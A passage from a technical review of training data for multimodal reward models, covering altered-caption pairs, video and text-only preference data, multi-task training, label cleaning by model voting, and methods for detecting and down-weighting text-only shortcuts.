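Li and colleagues also trained the small scoring layer on 15,000 RLAIF-V pairs. After they removed test pairs that overlapped with RLAIF-V, it scored 67.2% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 74.7% when trained on 15,000 pairs of captions with one altered detail. The captions were longer, so they supplied more than twice as much text. When the team trained the language model as well, the score with RLAIF-V pairs rose to 72.7%. Altered captions therefore work well for training a small scoring layer, but the experiment doesn't show that they are better than RLAIF-V pairs for training a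 full reward model.

### Detecting the edit instead of the error

A reward model trained on altered responses might learn to recognise the alteration rather than the mistake. In POVID's boat description, for example, GPT-4V added the fishing poles but also changed "leisurely activity" to "relaxing day on the water". If GPT-4V tends to use certain phrases when it rewrites answers, a reward model could identify the rejected response from those phrases without using the image.

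Li and colleagues give a mathematical reason to take this seriously. If a scorer could represent any function and trained only on comparisons between different captions, its ideal score would be

`score = (1/β) × log(p / q) + constant`

where `p` is the probability of the response among original captions for that image, `q` is its probability among altered ones, and `β` is a scaling factor, set to 0.1. The score measures how unlike an altered caption the response is. It has no separate term for how wrong the response is.

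The clearest evidence for the objection comes from a version trained to prefer human captions to a VLM's captions of the same images. It scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance. When it chose among 16 captions, it picked ones with more hallucinations than a random choice would have. The model had learned to distinguish human writing from machine writing, which doesn't help when machines wrote both responses. Training only on captions from other images failed in a similar way. That version reached 99% accuracy on pairs like those used in training but 55.9% on the benchmark, slightly worse than the untrained model.

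Changing a single word in a caption avoids most of these clues, since the author and length stay the same. To test whether the model still reacted to the editing itself, the team made harmless edits that kept the caption true. A model that only detected edits would choose the original. An untrained judge that measures only how probable the text is did so 91% of the time. Neither reward model was simply detecting edits. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the original 51.2% of the time, which is about chance, and the 8-billion-parameter model only 29.1% of the time. The larger model was clearly reacting to something other than truth, since it favoured the edited captions, and the team doesn't explain why.

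A broader form of the objection still holds, because recognising a planted mistake in a familiar sentence is easier than deciding which of 16 different captions is the most accurate. When Li and colleagues planted one error in a VLM's caption, their reward models ranked the original above the altered copy at least 93% of the time. But when the models chose among 16 captions written by the VLM, the chosen captions contained no fewer hallucinations than the VLM's default answer.

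The choice of planted errors also affects what the model learns. The team trained two scoring layers on different subsets of the altered captions. They scored almost the same on the informative categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. But on VL-RewardBench, one scored 6.4 points higher on hallucination pairs and the other scored 6.6 points higher on reasoning pairs.

Li and colleagues then went back to checking answers, this time using the VLM's own mistakes. They collected 3,462 pairs in which a verifier had marked one of the VLM's responses right and another wrong. For captions, the verifier compared the objects mentioned with a list of those in the image. The captions chosen by the retrained reward model included invented objects 5.1 percentage points less often than the VLM's default answers did. The reward model's score on VL-RewardBench fell from 67.9% to 61.5%.

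The same object check labelled the training pairs and measured the improvement, so the result doesn't show that captions became more accurate in other ways. On questions with known answers, the retrained model was no better at choosing responses than the team's earlier 8-billion-parameter version. A few thousand checked mistakes from the VLM itself did help with captions, though, after many more planted mistakes had not.

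## Filling the gaps in video, multi-image and text data

Altered captions and checked answers mostly add pairs about single images, which are already the most common kind in public corpora. Video is much scarcer. In MM-RLHF, 4,235 of about 30,000 questions (14%) are about video, and several later corpora have none.

The table groups six corpora by what the reward model has to judge. Its figures are numbers of questions for MM-RLHF, training examples for UnifiedReward, and pairs for the rest. Some of the UnifiedReward examples contain a single scored answer.

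| Corpus | Answers about images | Answers about video | Text-only answers | Generated images or video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | About 25,800 | 4,235 | None | None |
| UnifiedReward | 50,000 | 51,000 | None | 135,300 |
| Omni-Reward | 161,302 | None | 74,277 | 81,803 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | About 133,000 | None listed | About 57,000 | None |
| BaseReward | About 2.3 million | Not reported | About 570,000 | None |
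| DT2IT-MRM, before older datasets | 337,000 | None | None | 133,000 |

UnifiedReward's 51,000 video examples come from only 17,000 pairs of answers, taken from ShareGPTVideo, an existing collection in which every answer already had a score. Wang and colleagues used each pair once as a comparison and then used its two answers again as separate scoring examples.

Omni-Reward's models accept video, but none of the pairs that Jin and colleagues list contains an answer about a video. The closest are 11,795 pairs of generated videos.

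### Why video pairs are hard to make

A VLM usually receives a video as a series of sampled frames. The videos that Jin and colleagues chose for their own benchmark last 207 seconds on average, so a judge given eight evenly spaced frames would get one every 26 seconds. Sampling one frame per second would close most of the gaps. But if each frame took 200 tokens, the video alone would take up more than 41,000 tokens, which the judge would have to process for every comparison.

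Jin and colleagues illustrate the task with a question about what a boy did in a room. One answer is that he put books back on a shelf, then wiped the desk with a damp cloth, then swept up scraps of paper. The other is just that he was tidying up. If no sampled frame shows the cloth, a judge has no evidence that he wiped the desk and may treat a true statement as a hallucination. The vague answer is safer because almost any frame supports it. Labels based on too few frames could therefore teach a reward model to prefer vague answers.

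Human annotators can watch the whole video, but the average video in this benchmark takes almost three and a half minutes to watch, before they compare any answers. They may also need to replay parts to check the order of events.

LLaVA-Hound, a 2024 project on tuning VLMs for video, judged answers against captions instead of the video itself. GPT-4V wrote a detailed caption from sampled frames, and a language model that received only text scored answers against it. This is efficient because one caption can serve many questions and answers. However, if the caption mentions the books and scraps of paper in a scene but not the cloth, the judge will mark down an answer that correctly includes the cloth. A mistake in the caption can also affect every pair about that video. The reward model receives the video during training, but where the video and caption conflict, its labels favor answers that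 agree with the caption.

UnifiedReward's video pairs use questions from the same source as LLaVA-Hound's. After training the reward model, Wang and colleagues used it to label new answers from LLaVA-Video-7B, an open VLM. The VLM generated ten answers to each question, and the reward model compared them in five pairs, then scored each answer separately. The highest-scoring winner became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring loser the rejected one.

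The table compares DPO on these new pairs with DPO on LLaVA-Hound's data.

| Benchmark | Before DPO | LLaVA-Hound's pairs | UnifiedReward's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSRVTT | 52.8 | 56.8 | 65.0 |
| MSVD | 69.7 | 72.8 | 78.3 |
| TGIF | 51.9 | 54.9 | 59.7 |
| LongVideoBench | 58.1 | 58.0 | 58.4 |
| MLVU | 70.9 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| Video-MME | 63.3 | 63.0 | 63.5 |

GPT-3.5 graded the answers on the first three benchmarks, where the new pairs clearly worked better. The other three use multiple-choice questions, which the new pairs did not include, and their scores barely changed. On the long videos in Video-MME, the score rose only from 52.3 to 52.5. The new pairs seem to have improved how the VLM words its answers more than how well it follows a long video. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the new pairs also contain newly written answers.

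### Reusing judgements of generated images

People have compared far more generated images than answers about video. Each image comparison has one text prompt and two images, but a reward model for text answers takes one input and two text answers. Developers therefore have to rearrange the data.

Suppose the prompt is "a red kayak on a calm lake" and people preferred one image, `I_c`, to another, `I_r`. Omni-Reward, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, swaps the roles of text and image. The image becomes the input, and the original prompt `x` becomes the response. The reward model scores the words "a red kayak on a calm lake" once with each image, and training raises the score with the preferred image above the other:

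`loss = −log sigmoid(r(I_c, x) − r(I_r, x))`

For DT2IT-MRM, Zhang and colleagues instead put both images into the input, along with the prompt and an instruction `E` to compare them. The two responses are the sentences "Image 1 is better than Image 2" and "Image 2 is better than Image 1". The sentence that matches the human vote is the chosen response, `y_c`, and the other is the rejected one, `y_r`:

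`loss = −log sigmoid(r(X, y_c) − r(X, y_r))`

`X = (I_c, I_r, x, E)` or `(I_r, I_c, x, E)`

The order of the images is random, so the model can't succeed by always preferring the same sentence.

Zhang and colleagues argue that their version suits a VLM's existing image understanding. It also better matches what people voted on. If both pictures show a red kayak on a calm lake and people preferred one for its lighting, the prompt describes both equally well, but Omni-Reward's loss still requires the prompt to score higher with the preferred picture. In the DT2IT-MRM version, the input is a question about which image is better, and the label is the answer.

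To compare the two methods, Zhang and colleagues drew 50,000 pairs from EvalMuse and HPDv2, two datasets of human judgements on generated images, and trained a reward model on each version. The last two rows of the table come from a separate experiment with the same number of ordinary pairs.

| Training data (50,000 pairs) | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF benchmark | Overall accuracy |
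|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images, prompt as response | 46.0% | 55.0% | 47.6% | 53.0% |
| Generated images, both in the input | 56.5% | 65.0% | 59.4% | 63.1% |
| MM-RLHF | 51.2% | 75.7% | 94.7% | 71.2% |
| DT2IT-MRM's single-image pairs | 75.9% | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.5% |

The model learned almost nothing useful about text answers from the first version, since random guessing would score 50%. The second version did much better on all three benchmarks but was still 14.4 points behind DT2IT-MRM's own pairs. Judgements of generated images are therefore a poor replacement for judgements of answers.

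The rearranged pairs may still be a useful addition. When Zhang and colleagues added 133,000 of them to their 337,000 single-image pairs, overall accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.4%, a gain of about 43 of the 6,128 test pairs. They did not try adding the same number of ordinary pairs instead, but that would probably have helped little, since adding more ordinary pairs had barely raised accuracy before.

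The 133,000 pairs also train DT2IT-MRM on prompts that contain more than one image, but every prompt asks which of two generated pictures is better. Users are more likely to ask how two charts differ or which of several receipts has the highest total. Zhang and colleagues report no separate results for multi-image questions, so it is unclear whether the model improved on them.

### What text-only pairs add

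Text-only preference pairs are plentiful, and some of what a reward model learns from them also applies to answers about images. For example, an answer can ignore the question or make an arithmetic mistake whether or not the prompt includes an image.

*BaseReward* tests this by training a separate reward model on each of eleven datasets, each starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows results for seven of them. The last column averages the scores on two text-only benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench.

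| Dataset | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Its hallucination pairs | Multimodal RewardBench | Text benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V (multimodal) | 83,000 | 73.2% | 92.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| MMPR (multimodal) | 2 million | 78.7% | 95.5% | 69.8% | 64.7% |
| R1-Reward (multimodal) | 200,000 | 75.6% | 78.4% | 67.9% | 71.2% |
| Tülu 3 (text) | 65,000 | 55.1% | 60.4% | 70.1% | 71.2% |
| OLMo 2 (text) | 378,000 | 59.8% | 57.6% | 71.4% | 75.2% |
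| UltraFeedback, clearest pairs (text) | 63,000 | 56.1% | 62.6% | 68.4% | 76.9% |
| SHP (text) | 348,000 | 35.9% | Not reported | 55.9% | 61.8% |

On Multimodal RewardBench, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 did slightly better than all three multimodal datasets, although neither contains images. (Another table in the paper gives a lower score for R1-Reward, 61.7%.) Even on the benchmark's visual question-answering pairs, the three best text datasets in the table scored between 83.0% and 85.8%, against 79.5% to 84.1% for the multimodal ones.

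The base VLM could already relate images to words, so the text pairs may have needed to teach it only what makes an answer better. Another possibility is that some of the benchmark's labels can be predicted from the wording of the answers alone. Running the same test without the images would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

Text data showed its clearest limit in hallucination detection. The model trained on MMPR judged 95.5% of VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs correctly, while no model trained on a text dataset exceeded 62.6%. Text pairs may teach a model to penalize answers that contradict themselves, but they give it no practice at checking claims against an image.

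*BaseReward* attributes the good results on Multimodal RewardBench to the safety and mathematics content of the text data, but that explanation fits only some of the figures. On safety pairs, Tülu 3 scored 94.7% and UltraFeedback only 60.2%, while MMPR reached 97.7% without any text-only pairs.

Some datasets, both text and multimodal, were of little use for training reward models. A model trained on SHP, a text dataset with 348,000 pairs, scored only 35.9% on VL-RewardBench. Models trained on two multimodal datasets, MMIF and OmniAlign-V, scored 43.2% and 46.0%. MMIF had worked well for DPO, so a dataset can be good for tuning a VLM without being enough to train a general reward model. IXC-2.5-Reward's corpus includes SHP, and Omni-Reward's includes 50,000 OmniAlign-V pairs.

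Choosing pairs carefully can also save a lot of training. *BaseReward* compared training on 300,000 UltraFeedback pairs with training on a subset of 63,000 whose answers differed most in score. The smaller set scored higher on the text benchmarks (76.9% versus 75.3%), but one point lower on VL-RewardBench and 2.7 points lower on Multimodal RewardBench. This is some evidence against the view in *DT2IT-MRM* that strong preferences require a lot of data, at least for text.

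The final BaseReward mix is about 20% text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on all seven datasets in the mix scored 79.9% on VL-RewardBench and 72.6% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly higher than with the best single dataset for each benchmark. Text pairs therefore did not stop the model from learning to detect hallucinations. But the paper does not compare the full mix with its three multimodal datasets alone, so the contribution of the text is unknown. On the text benchmarks, the model scored 74.8% with the full mix, lower than with the UltraFeedback subset alone.

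Wang and colleagues trained Skywork-VL Reward in two stages. They used only multimodal pairs for the first two epochs, or passes through the data, then added text-only pairs for another two. They cut the learning rate to a tenth for the second stage, which limits how far the new pairs can change what the model has already learned about images.

The finished model scored 90.1% on RewardBench, compared with 82.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without this training and 93.1% for the best text-only reward models in the comparison. Its developers don't report scores from before the second stage, so the gain from adding text is unclear. RoVRM used the opposite order and also did well, but neither team's published results show which order is better.

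### Training on several tasks together

UnifiedReward is a generative reward model trained jointly to judge answers about images, answers about video, generated images and generated videos. It outputs verdicts such as "response 1 is better than response 2", with reasons if the dataset includes them. Wang and colleagues kept each dataset's own scoring scale and described it in the prompt instead of converting every score to a common scale.

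They also trained the base model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, on each task separately to see how well the training transferred to other tasks. The table shows accuracy on image answers from VL-RewardBench and on 1,000 video test examples from ShareGPTVideo.

| Training data | Answers about images | Answers about video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| Answers about images | 47.4% | 61.5% |
| Answers about video | 40.2% | 74.2% |
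| Generated images | 41.0% | 55.8% |
| Generated videos | 36.0% | 62.7% |
| All four | 66.1% | 84.0% |

Training on each task improved results on every other, and training on all four together worked best. The video results are probably inflated because the test examples come from the same source as the training pairs. The image results for single tasks are all below 50%, so part of the improvement may come from correcting the base model's systematic errors in judging.

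On images, accuracy improved mostly on hallucination pairs. Training on image answers alone gave 38.3% accuracy on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, and training on the full mix gave 78.4%. On reasoning pairs, accuracy rose only from 54.5% to 60.5%.

The full mix is also the largest, so its size alone might explain its better results. Wang and colleagues repeated the single-task data until each model had trained for as many steps as UnifiedReward. Accuracy rose by less than two points, to 49.0% for images and 75.5% for video. This rules out longer training as the main cause, but not the larger number of distinct examples.

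Another of their experiments is more convincing. A reward model trained on a mix of 10,000 examples from each task scored 58.1% on VL-RewardBench, while one trained on 50,000 image examples scored 47.4%. On video, the model trained on the mix scored 73.0%, almost as much as one trained on 51,000 video examples. Both comparisons favour variety, since the mix has fewer examples in total and far fewer from the task being tested.

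Accuracy on a task can fall when its share of the training data shrinks, even if the number of examples stays the same. When Wang and colleagues kept 10,000 examples of generated video but tripled the data for the other tasks, accuracy on generated video fell from 71.5% to 69.8%. When they tripled the video data too, it rose to 72.9%. The drop is small, but it suggests that adding more image pairs to a corpus without adding video could make a reward model slightly less accurate on video.

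Jin and colleagues found a less favourable pattern with Omni-Reward. They trained MiniCPM-o-2.6, an open model that accepts images, video and audio, on different parts of their corpus. The table shows the model's accuracy on three kinds of text answer in their benchmark, which includes ties.

| Training data | Text-only answers | Answers about images | Answers about video |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 51.9% | 61.0% |
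| Text-only answers | 74.3% | 54.7% | 66.4% |
| Answers about images | 74.5% | 59.6% | 66.8% |
| Generated images and videos | 52.3% | 45.8% | 51.5% |
| Full corpus | 75.3% | 60.2% | 68.9% |
| Full corpus without written preferences | 54.9% | 49.8% | 64.8% |

Text pairs and image pairs both improved the model's judgement of video answers, although neither contains any video. Pairs of generated images and videos made it worse at judging all three kinds of text answer, whereas the same kinds of data had helped in UnifiedReward's experiments.

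The format of the data may explain the disagreement. UnifiedReward receives both generated images and writes which is better, much as in the DT2IT-MRM method. Omni-Reward gives the same text a different score depending on the image, and that format performed close to chance in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The base models and benchmarks also differ, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

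Some of what carried over from text to video may have been the skill of following a written criterion. Every pair in the benchmark comes with one. About 69,000 of Omni-Reward's pairs also come with a written preference, such as a request for a concrete account of a boy's actions or a brief summary. Removing those pairs cut accuracy on text-only answers from 75.3% to 54.9% (last row of the table).

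Jin and colleagues also compared the scores of many models across tasks. Models that judged answers about images well usually judged answers about video well too, with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation between judging answers about video and judging generated videos was only 0.22. This suggests that judging answers about video has more in common with judging answers about images than with judging generated videos. It doesn't show that training on one task improves another, since a strong base model may be good at several.

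This may explain how Omni-Reward can judge answers about videos without training on preference pairs of them. Its discriminative model scored 68.9% on such answers in Jin and colleagues' benchmark, compared with 69.5% for UnifiedReward, which had 51,000 training examples of this kind. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, simply prompted to act as a judge, scored 68.4%. On this test, starting with a better VLM helped about as much as collecting video preferences.

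## Finding and removing noise and shortcuts

Adding preference pairs can make a reward model worse. Zhang and colleagues first trained DT2IT-MRM on 470,000 pairs, and it scored 79.4% overall on three benchmarks. When they added five open datasets, which doubled the training data, the score fell to 75.5%. Cleaning the same five datasets before adding them raised the score to 80.5%.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF benchmark | Overall accuracy |
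|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data | 470,000 | 79.1% | 79.3% | 84.7% | 79.4% |
| With five uncleaned datasets | 942,000 | 77.9% | 74.2% | 92.9% | 75.5% |
| With three cleaned datasets | 869,000 | 82.1% | 79.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| With all five cleaned | 929,000 | 83.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% | 80.5% |

Most of the fall came from Multimodal RewardBench, which supplies 77% of the test pairs. The uncleaned data helped on the MM-RLHF benchmark, probably because the added data included MM-RLHF's training pairs. The unweighted average of the three scores rose slightly, from 81.0% to 81.7%.

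Weaker labels would explain the lower overall accuracy, since reward models trained on RLAIF-V, VLFeedback or MM-RLHF alone scored only 71% to 73%. A model that gets half of its training data from such sources should score between that range and 79.4%.

Text-only research has produced similar results. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that a reward model trained on a small, heavily filtered dataset scored 93.7% on RewardBench, better than versions trained on larger and noisier data. *BaseReward* left out whole datasets, including SHP and OmniAlign-V, which had produced weak reward models when used alone for training.

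### Voting on the labels

The first step of the cleaning method comes from research on text. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders. They then measured how strongly the models supported each label:

`strength = average of (r_chosen − r_rejected) over all the reward models`

A negative strength means that the models, on average, score the rejected answer higher than the chosen one, even though they were all trained on the opposite label. This can happen because a few wrong labels have less influence than many correct labels on similar pairs.

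In HH-RLHF, a text dataset from Anthropic with human labels, about 25% of the pairs had negative strength. To check whether those labels were wrong, the team had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest strength, 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. Flipping the labels of the lowest-strength pairs produced a better reward model than leaving them unchanged.

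Zhang and colleagues use this vote as the first of three steps. The table shows four invented pairs with the average gap from several reward models. The correct answers are "Yellow", "90" and "29.70", and both descriptions of the street are accurate.

| Prompt | Labelled as chosen | Labelled as rejected | Average score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the kayaker's clothes | "Yellow" | "Red" | 2.1 |
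| Difference in bicycle rentals | "45" | "90" | −2.8 |
| Total on a receipt | "29.70" | "30.00" | −0.2 |
| Description of a street | "A street with parked cars" | "A street lined with cars" | 0.3 |

1. **Flip the most doubtful labels.** The method takes the pairs with a negative gap and flips the lower half. Here two pairs are negative, so it flips only the bicycle-rental pair, which now correctly prefers "90".
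2. **Keep the pairs that the current model agrees with.** The reward model trained so far scores all four pairs. Suppose it prefers "Yellow" and "90", but also "30.00" and "A street lined with cars". The first two pairs match their labels and stay in the data.
3. **Relabel the rest.** Several VLMs compare the answers in the other two pairs, each doing so twice with the order swapped. If three VLMs cast six votes and five favour "29.70", that pair keeps its original label. If the votes on the street descriptions split three to three, the method discards the pair.

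Swapping the order reduces position bias, and sending only the disputed pairs to VLMs keeps the cost down.

After cleaning some datasets, Zhang and colleagues added them to the training data and trained a new reward model. They used it to recheck the combined data, starting from the second step, and then trained again. A better reward model should find more of the remaining mistakes. They did this twice, first with RLAIF-V, POVID and VLFeedback, then with WildVision-Battle and MM-RLHF.

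The cleaned training set is only about 13,000 pairs smaller than the uncleaned one, so most of the improvement probably came from correcting labels rather than discarding pairs. The gain over the starting data was much smaller, only 1.1 points, even though the cleaned set has nearly twice as many pairs. Almost all of that gain came from VL-RewardBench, which draws on the same sources as four of the five added datasets. Zhang and colleagues removed pairs that overlapped with the benchmarks, but the added data would still resemble VL-RewardBench more than the other benchmarks.

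### Rewriting weak answers

For Skywork-VL Reward, Wang and colleagues started with LLaVA-Critic, RLAIF-V and a text-only dataset of 80,000 pairs. They cleaned this data in three stages, filtering pairs and rewriting some answers.

The first filtering stage removed duplicates and near-duplicates. It also compared the labels with GPT-4o's judgements and dropped pairs with ambiguous or low-confidence preferences. This left about 200,000 pairs. The sources had about 276,000 examples, but many of those in LLaVA-Critic contain only one answer, so the difference does not show how many pairs the filters rejected.

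In the second stage, they trained a temporary reward model on the 200,000 pairs and used it to score all the data. If a chosen answer scored low, or barely higher than the rejected one, GPT-4o wrote a new chosen answer. About 150,000 pairs remained. The paper describes only rewriting at this stage, so it is unclear why the number fell by 50,000.

The third stage added the in-house human comparisons, which brought the total to about 190,000. These mostly cover problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Skywork's own reasoning VLM wrote 47.4% of the responses, working directly from the image. For the others, an InternVL model described the image and DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model, worked from the description. DeepSeek-R1 therefore had no access to details the description left out, such as an angle in a diagram.

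The rewriting in the second stage probably creates a style shortcut. GPT-4o rewrites only chosen answers, so a reward model can identify the chosen answer by GPT-4o's style. The paper also doesn't describe any check that the new answer is better. If GPT-4o misreads a chart, the new pair trains the reward model to prefer both GPT-4o's style and its mistake. How much this matters depends on how many answers GPT-4o rewrote, which the paper doesn't report.

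The finished model is sensitive to style. In one example from the paper, two answers both correctly give the area of a sector of a circle as π/4. The preferred answer scores 5.86, and the other scores −15.5 because, according to the paper, it repeats the word "wait" too often. The preferred answer also contains "wait" several times. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap in scores corresponds to odds of almost two billion to one in favor of the preferred answer.

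Wang and colleagues present this as a strength, since users generally prefer a clear solution to a rambling one. But they don't show how the model scores a rambling correct answer against a concise wrong one. The example also doesn't show that GPT-4o's rewriting caused the penalty, because the model could have learned the same preference from the human comparisons of reasoning in the third stage.

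### Keeping only unanimous pairs

*Learning What Matters*, from April 2026, describes a stricter filter that doesn't flip labels or rewrite answers. It starts with about 414,200 pairs from seven datasets, three labeled mainly by AI and four mainly by humans. The judges are three large open VLMs: Qwen3-VL-235B, GLM-4.5V and InternVL3-78B.

Each judge first picks the three most relevant criteria for a question from a list of 21, such as object counting or geometry. It then compares the answers on the agreed criteria and gives an overall preference. The filter keeps a pair only if all three judges agree with the original label. About 321,300 pairs passed, or 77.6%.

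The 22.4% of pairs that the filter discarded may have been labelled correctly. If every original label were correct and each of the three judges independently got 92% of pairs right, all three would be right on only 78% of pairs (0.92³). The filter would then discard the other 22%, nearly as many as it did in practice. The pairs lost this way would tend to be difficult ones, from which a reward model might have learned the most.

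The paper's ablations change the design of the reward model but not the filter, so they don't show how much the filtering helped. A plain reward model trained on 200,000 of the filtered pairs scored 64.6% on VL-RewardBench. In *BaseReward*, a model built on the same VLM scored 73.2% after training on RLAIF-V's 83,000 pairs without this filter. The training settings differed, but the comparison suggests that agreement among judges is not enough to make a good training set.

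### Picking the winner without the image

Correcting labels does not remove text-only shortcuts, where the wording of a correctly labeled pair reveals which answer was chosen. A reward model can then pick that answer without using the image, so it learns little from the pair about checking claims.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested for such shortcuts in three datasets: VLFeedback, which AI judges labelled; POVID, in which GPT-4V planted errors; and RLHF-V, in which people corrected answers. For each dataset, the researchers trained reward models based on InternVL2-8B, with and without the images, and tested them on unseen pairs from the same dataset.

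| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Removing the images made almost no difference. The result in the last row is the most worrying, because those models had images throughout training and still lost only 2.8 points on average without them.

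POVID's result confirms that a model can detect GPT-4V's edits instead of the errors they introduce. When GPT-4V added mistakes to an answer, it often included descriptive details unrelated to the question. A reward model can learn to reject answers with such details, whether or not the details are true.

Length explains only part of the effect. The chosen answer is longer in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 31.5% of POVID pairs. When Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test data, the text-only models' accuracy fell only slightly. A length filter like the one used for IXC-2.5-Reward would therefore leave most of these shortcuts in place.

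Some text-only judgements are legitimate, such as marking down an answer that ignores the question. But if the reward models had mainly learned such general rules, they should also have worked on other datasets. The next table shows how the models trained with images performed on all three datasets.

| Training data | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
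| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the others. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID's test pairs but slightly below chance on RLHF-V.

Dataset size had little effect on generalization. The model trained on VLFeedback, the largest of the three datasets, generalized best, but cutting its training set from about 79,000 prompts to 3,000 lowered average accuracy on the other two datasets only from 79.3% to 78.8%. Dividing each image into more pieces, which gives the model finer visual detail, helped somewhat, but going from six to 12 added little.

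To measure how much the models relied on shortcuts, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set into pairs that a text-only reward model judged correctly and pairs it got wrong. The standard reward models were, on average, 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. This figure probably overstates their dependence on wording, because pairs that a text-only model misjudges are also more likely to be difficult or mislabelled.

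Shortcuts can also affect training with verifiers. According to *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), VLMs trained by reinforcement learning without images still achieved much of the usual gain when tested with images. A 3-billion-parameter model improved about half as much as it did when trained with real images, and a 7-billion-parameter model improved nearly four fifths as much.

The paper recommends training on questions that a model can't answer without visual evidence. In one set, the question stays the same while the scene changes, so the model has to find the target in the picture. Training on these scenes raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding the target from 42.5% to 87.5%. Training with blank grey images instead produced almost no gain. Developers could build preference pairs similarly, for example by using the same question and pair of answers with two bar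 charts, each of which makes a different answer correct.

### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Li and colleagues leave the datasets as they are and change how much each pair counts. They train two copies of the reward model side by side, one with images and one without. The weight of a pair depends on the two models' losses:

`weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + loss with image)`

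The model with images then multiplies its usual Bradley-Terry loss by this weight. The table works this out for three invented pairs.

| Pair | Text-only loss | Loss with image | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording gives away the answer | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Only the image settles the question | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The label is wrong | 2.50 | 3.00 | 0.45 |

Training gives the first pair much less weight than the second, so it concentrates on cases where the image matters. The developers discard the text-only model after training, so the finished reward model needs no more compute to run than a standard one.

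The text-only model also does poorly on the third pair because its label is wrong, so that pair gets more than twice the weight of the easy pair. The method could therefore amplify noise. Cleaning with reward models has the opposite problem, since it readily keeps pairs whose labels can be predicted from their wording. A developer who wants to use both methods should probably correct the labels before adjusting the weights.

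In the experiments, the benefit outweighed any harm from noise. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training dataset's test pairs fell only from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data.

The reward models also became better at choosing among new answers. Li and colleagues had InternVL2-8B generate 64 answers to each question and kept the one each reward model scored highest. GPT-4o graded the selected answers, and higher scores are better on all three benchmarks.

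| Training data and method | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench, graded with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

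Reweighting improved every score. Without it, selection sometimes gave worse results than no selection. The standard POVID model lowered the LLaVA-Bench score by 3.7 points, and the standard RLHF-V model lowered the MM-Vet score by 3.5. VLFeedback was still the best dataset on all three benchmarks, so reweighting only partly makes up for a poor training set.

### Whether cleaning passes on the models' errors

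All three cleaning pipelines rely on models to decide which labels are right, so those models' mistakes could end up in the cleaned data. Suppose the voting reward models in Zhang and colleagues' method strongly prefer "30.00" as the total on the receipt. The first step then flips the correct label. If the current model makes the same mistake, it agrees with the flipped label, and the pair stays in the data without any VLM checking it.

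The benchmark results rule out the strongest form of this objection. People made or checked the labels on all three benchmarks, and cleaning the data raised overall accuracy by five points, so it must have corrected more harmful labels than it created. The text-only results also support the vote. GPT-4 was not used in the vote, yet its judgments differed from most of the labels that Wang and colleagues had found doubtful. But its judgments matched the original label on 16.4% of the most doubtful pairs, so flipping them all would have introduced some new mistakes.

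The results better fit a milder objection, that the cleaned data may teach the current model little that is new because the second step favours pairs that match what it already prefers. On Multimodal RewardBench, the broadest of the three tests, adding 459,000 pairs left accuracy unchanged at 79.3%. The 4.4-point gain on VL-RewardBench shows that the pairs did add something, although that benchmark is also the closest to the added data.

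Cleaning may also override good human labels. With MM-RLHF's original labels, the reward model scored 92.9% on the MM-RLHF benchmark, and with the cleaned labels it scored 89.4%. The difference is about six of 170 pairs, too few to show that the annotators were right and the models wrong.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If the three VLMs in *Learning What Matters* were each wrong on 8% of pairs independently, all three would be wrong together on about one pair in 2,000. Shared weaknesses would make this far more common. The paper acknowledges that its labels may still reflect the judges' biases and suggests more human checking.

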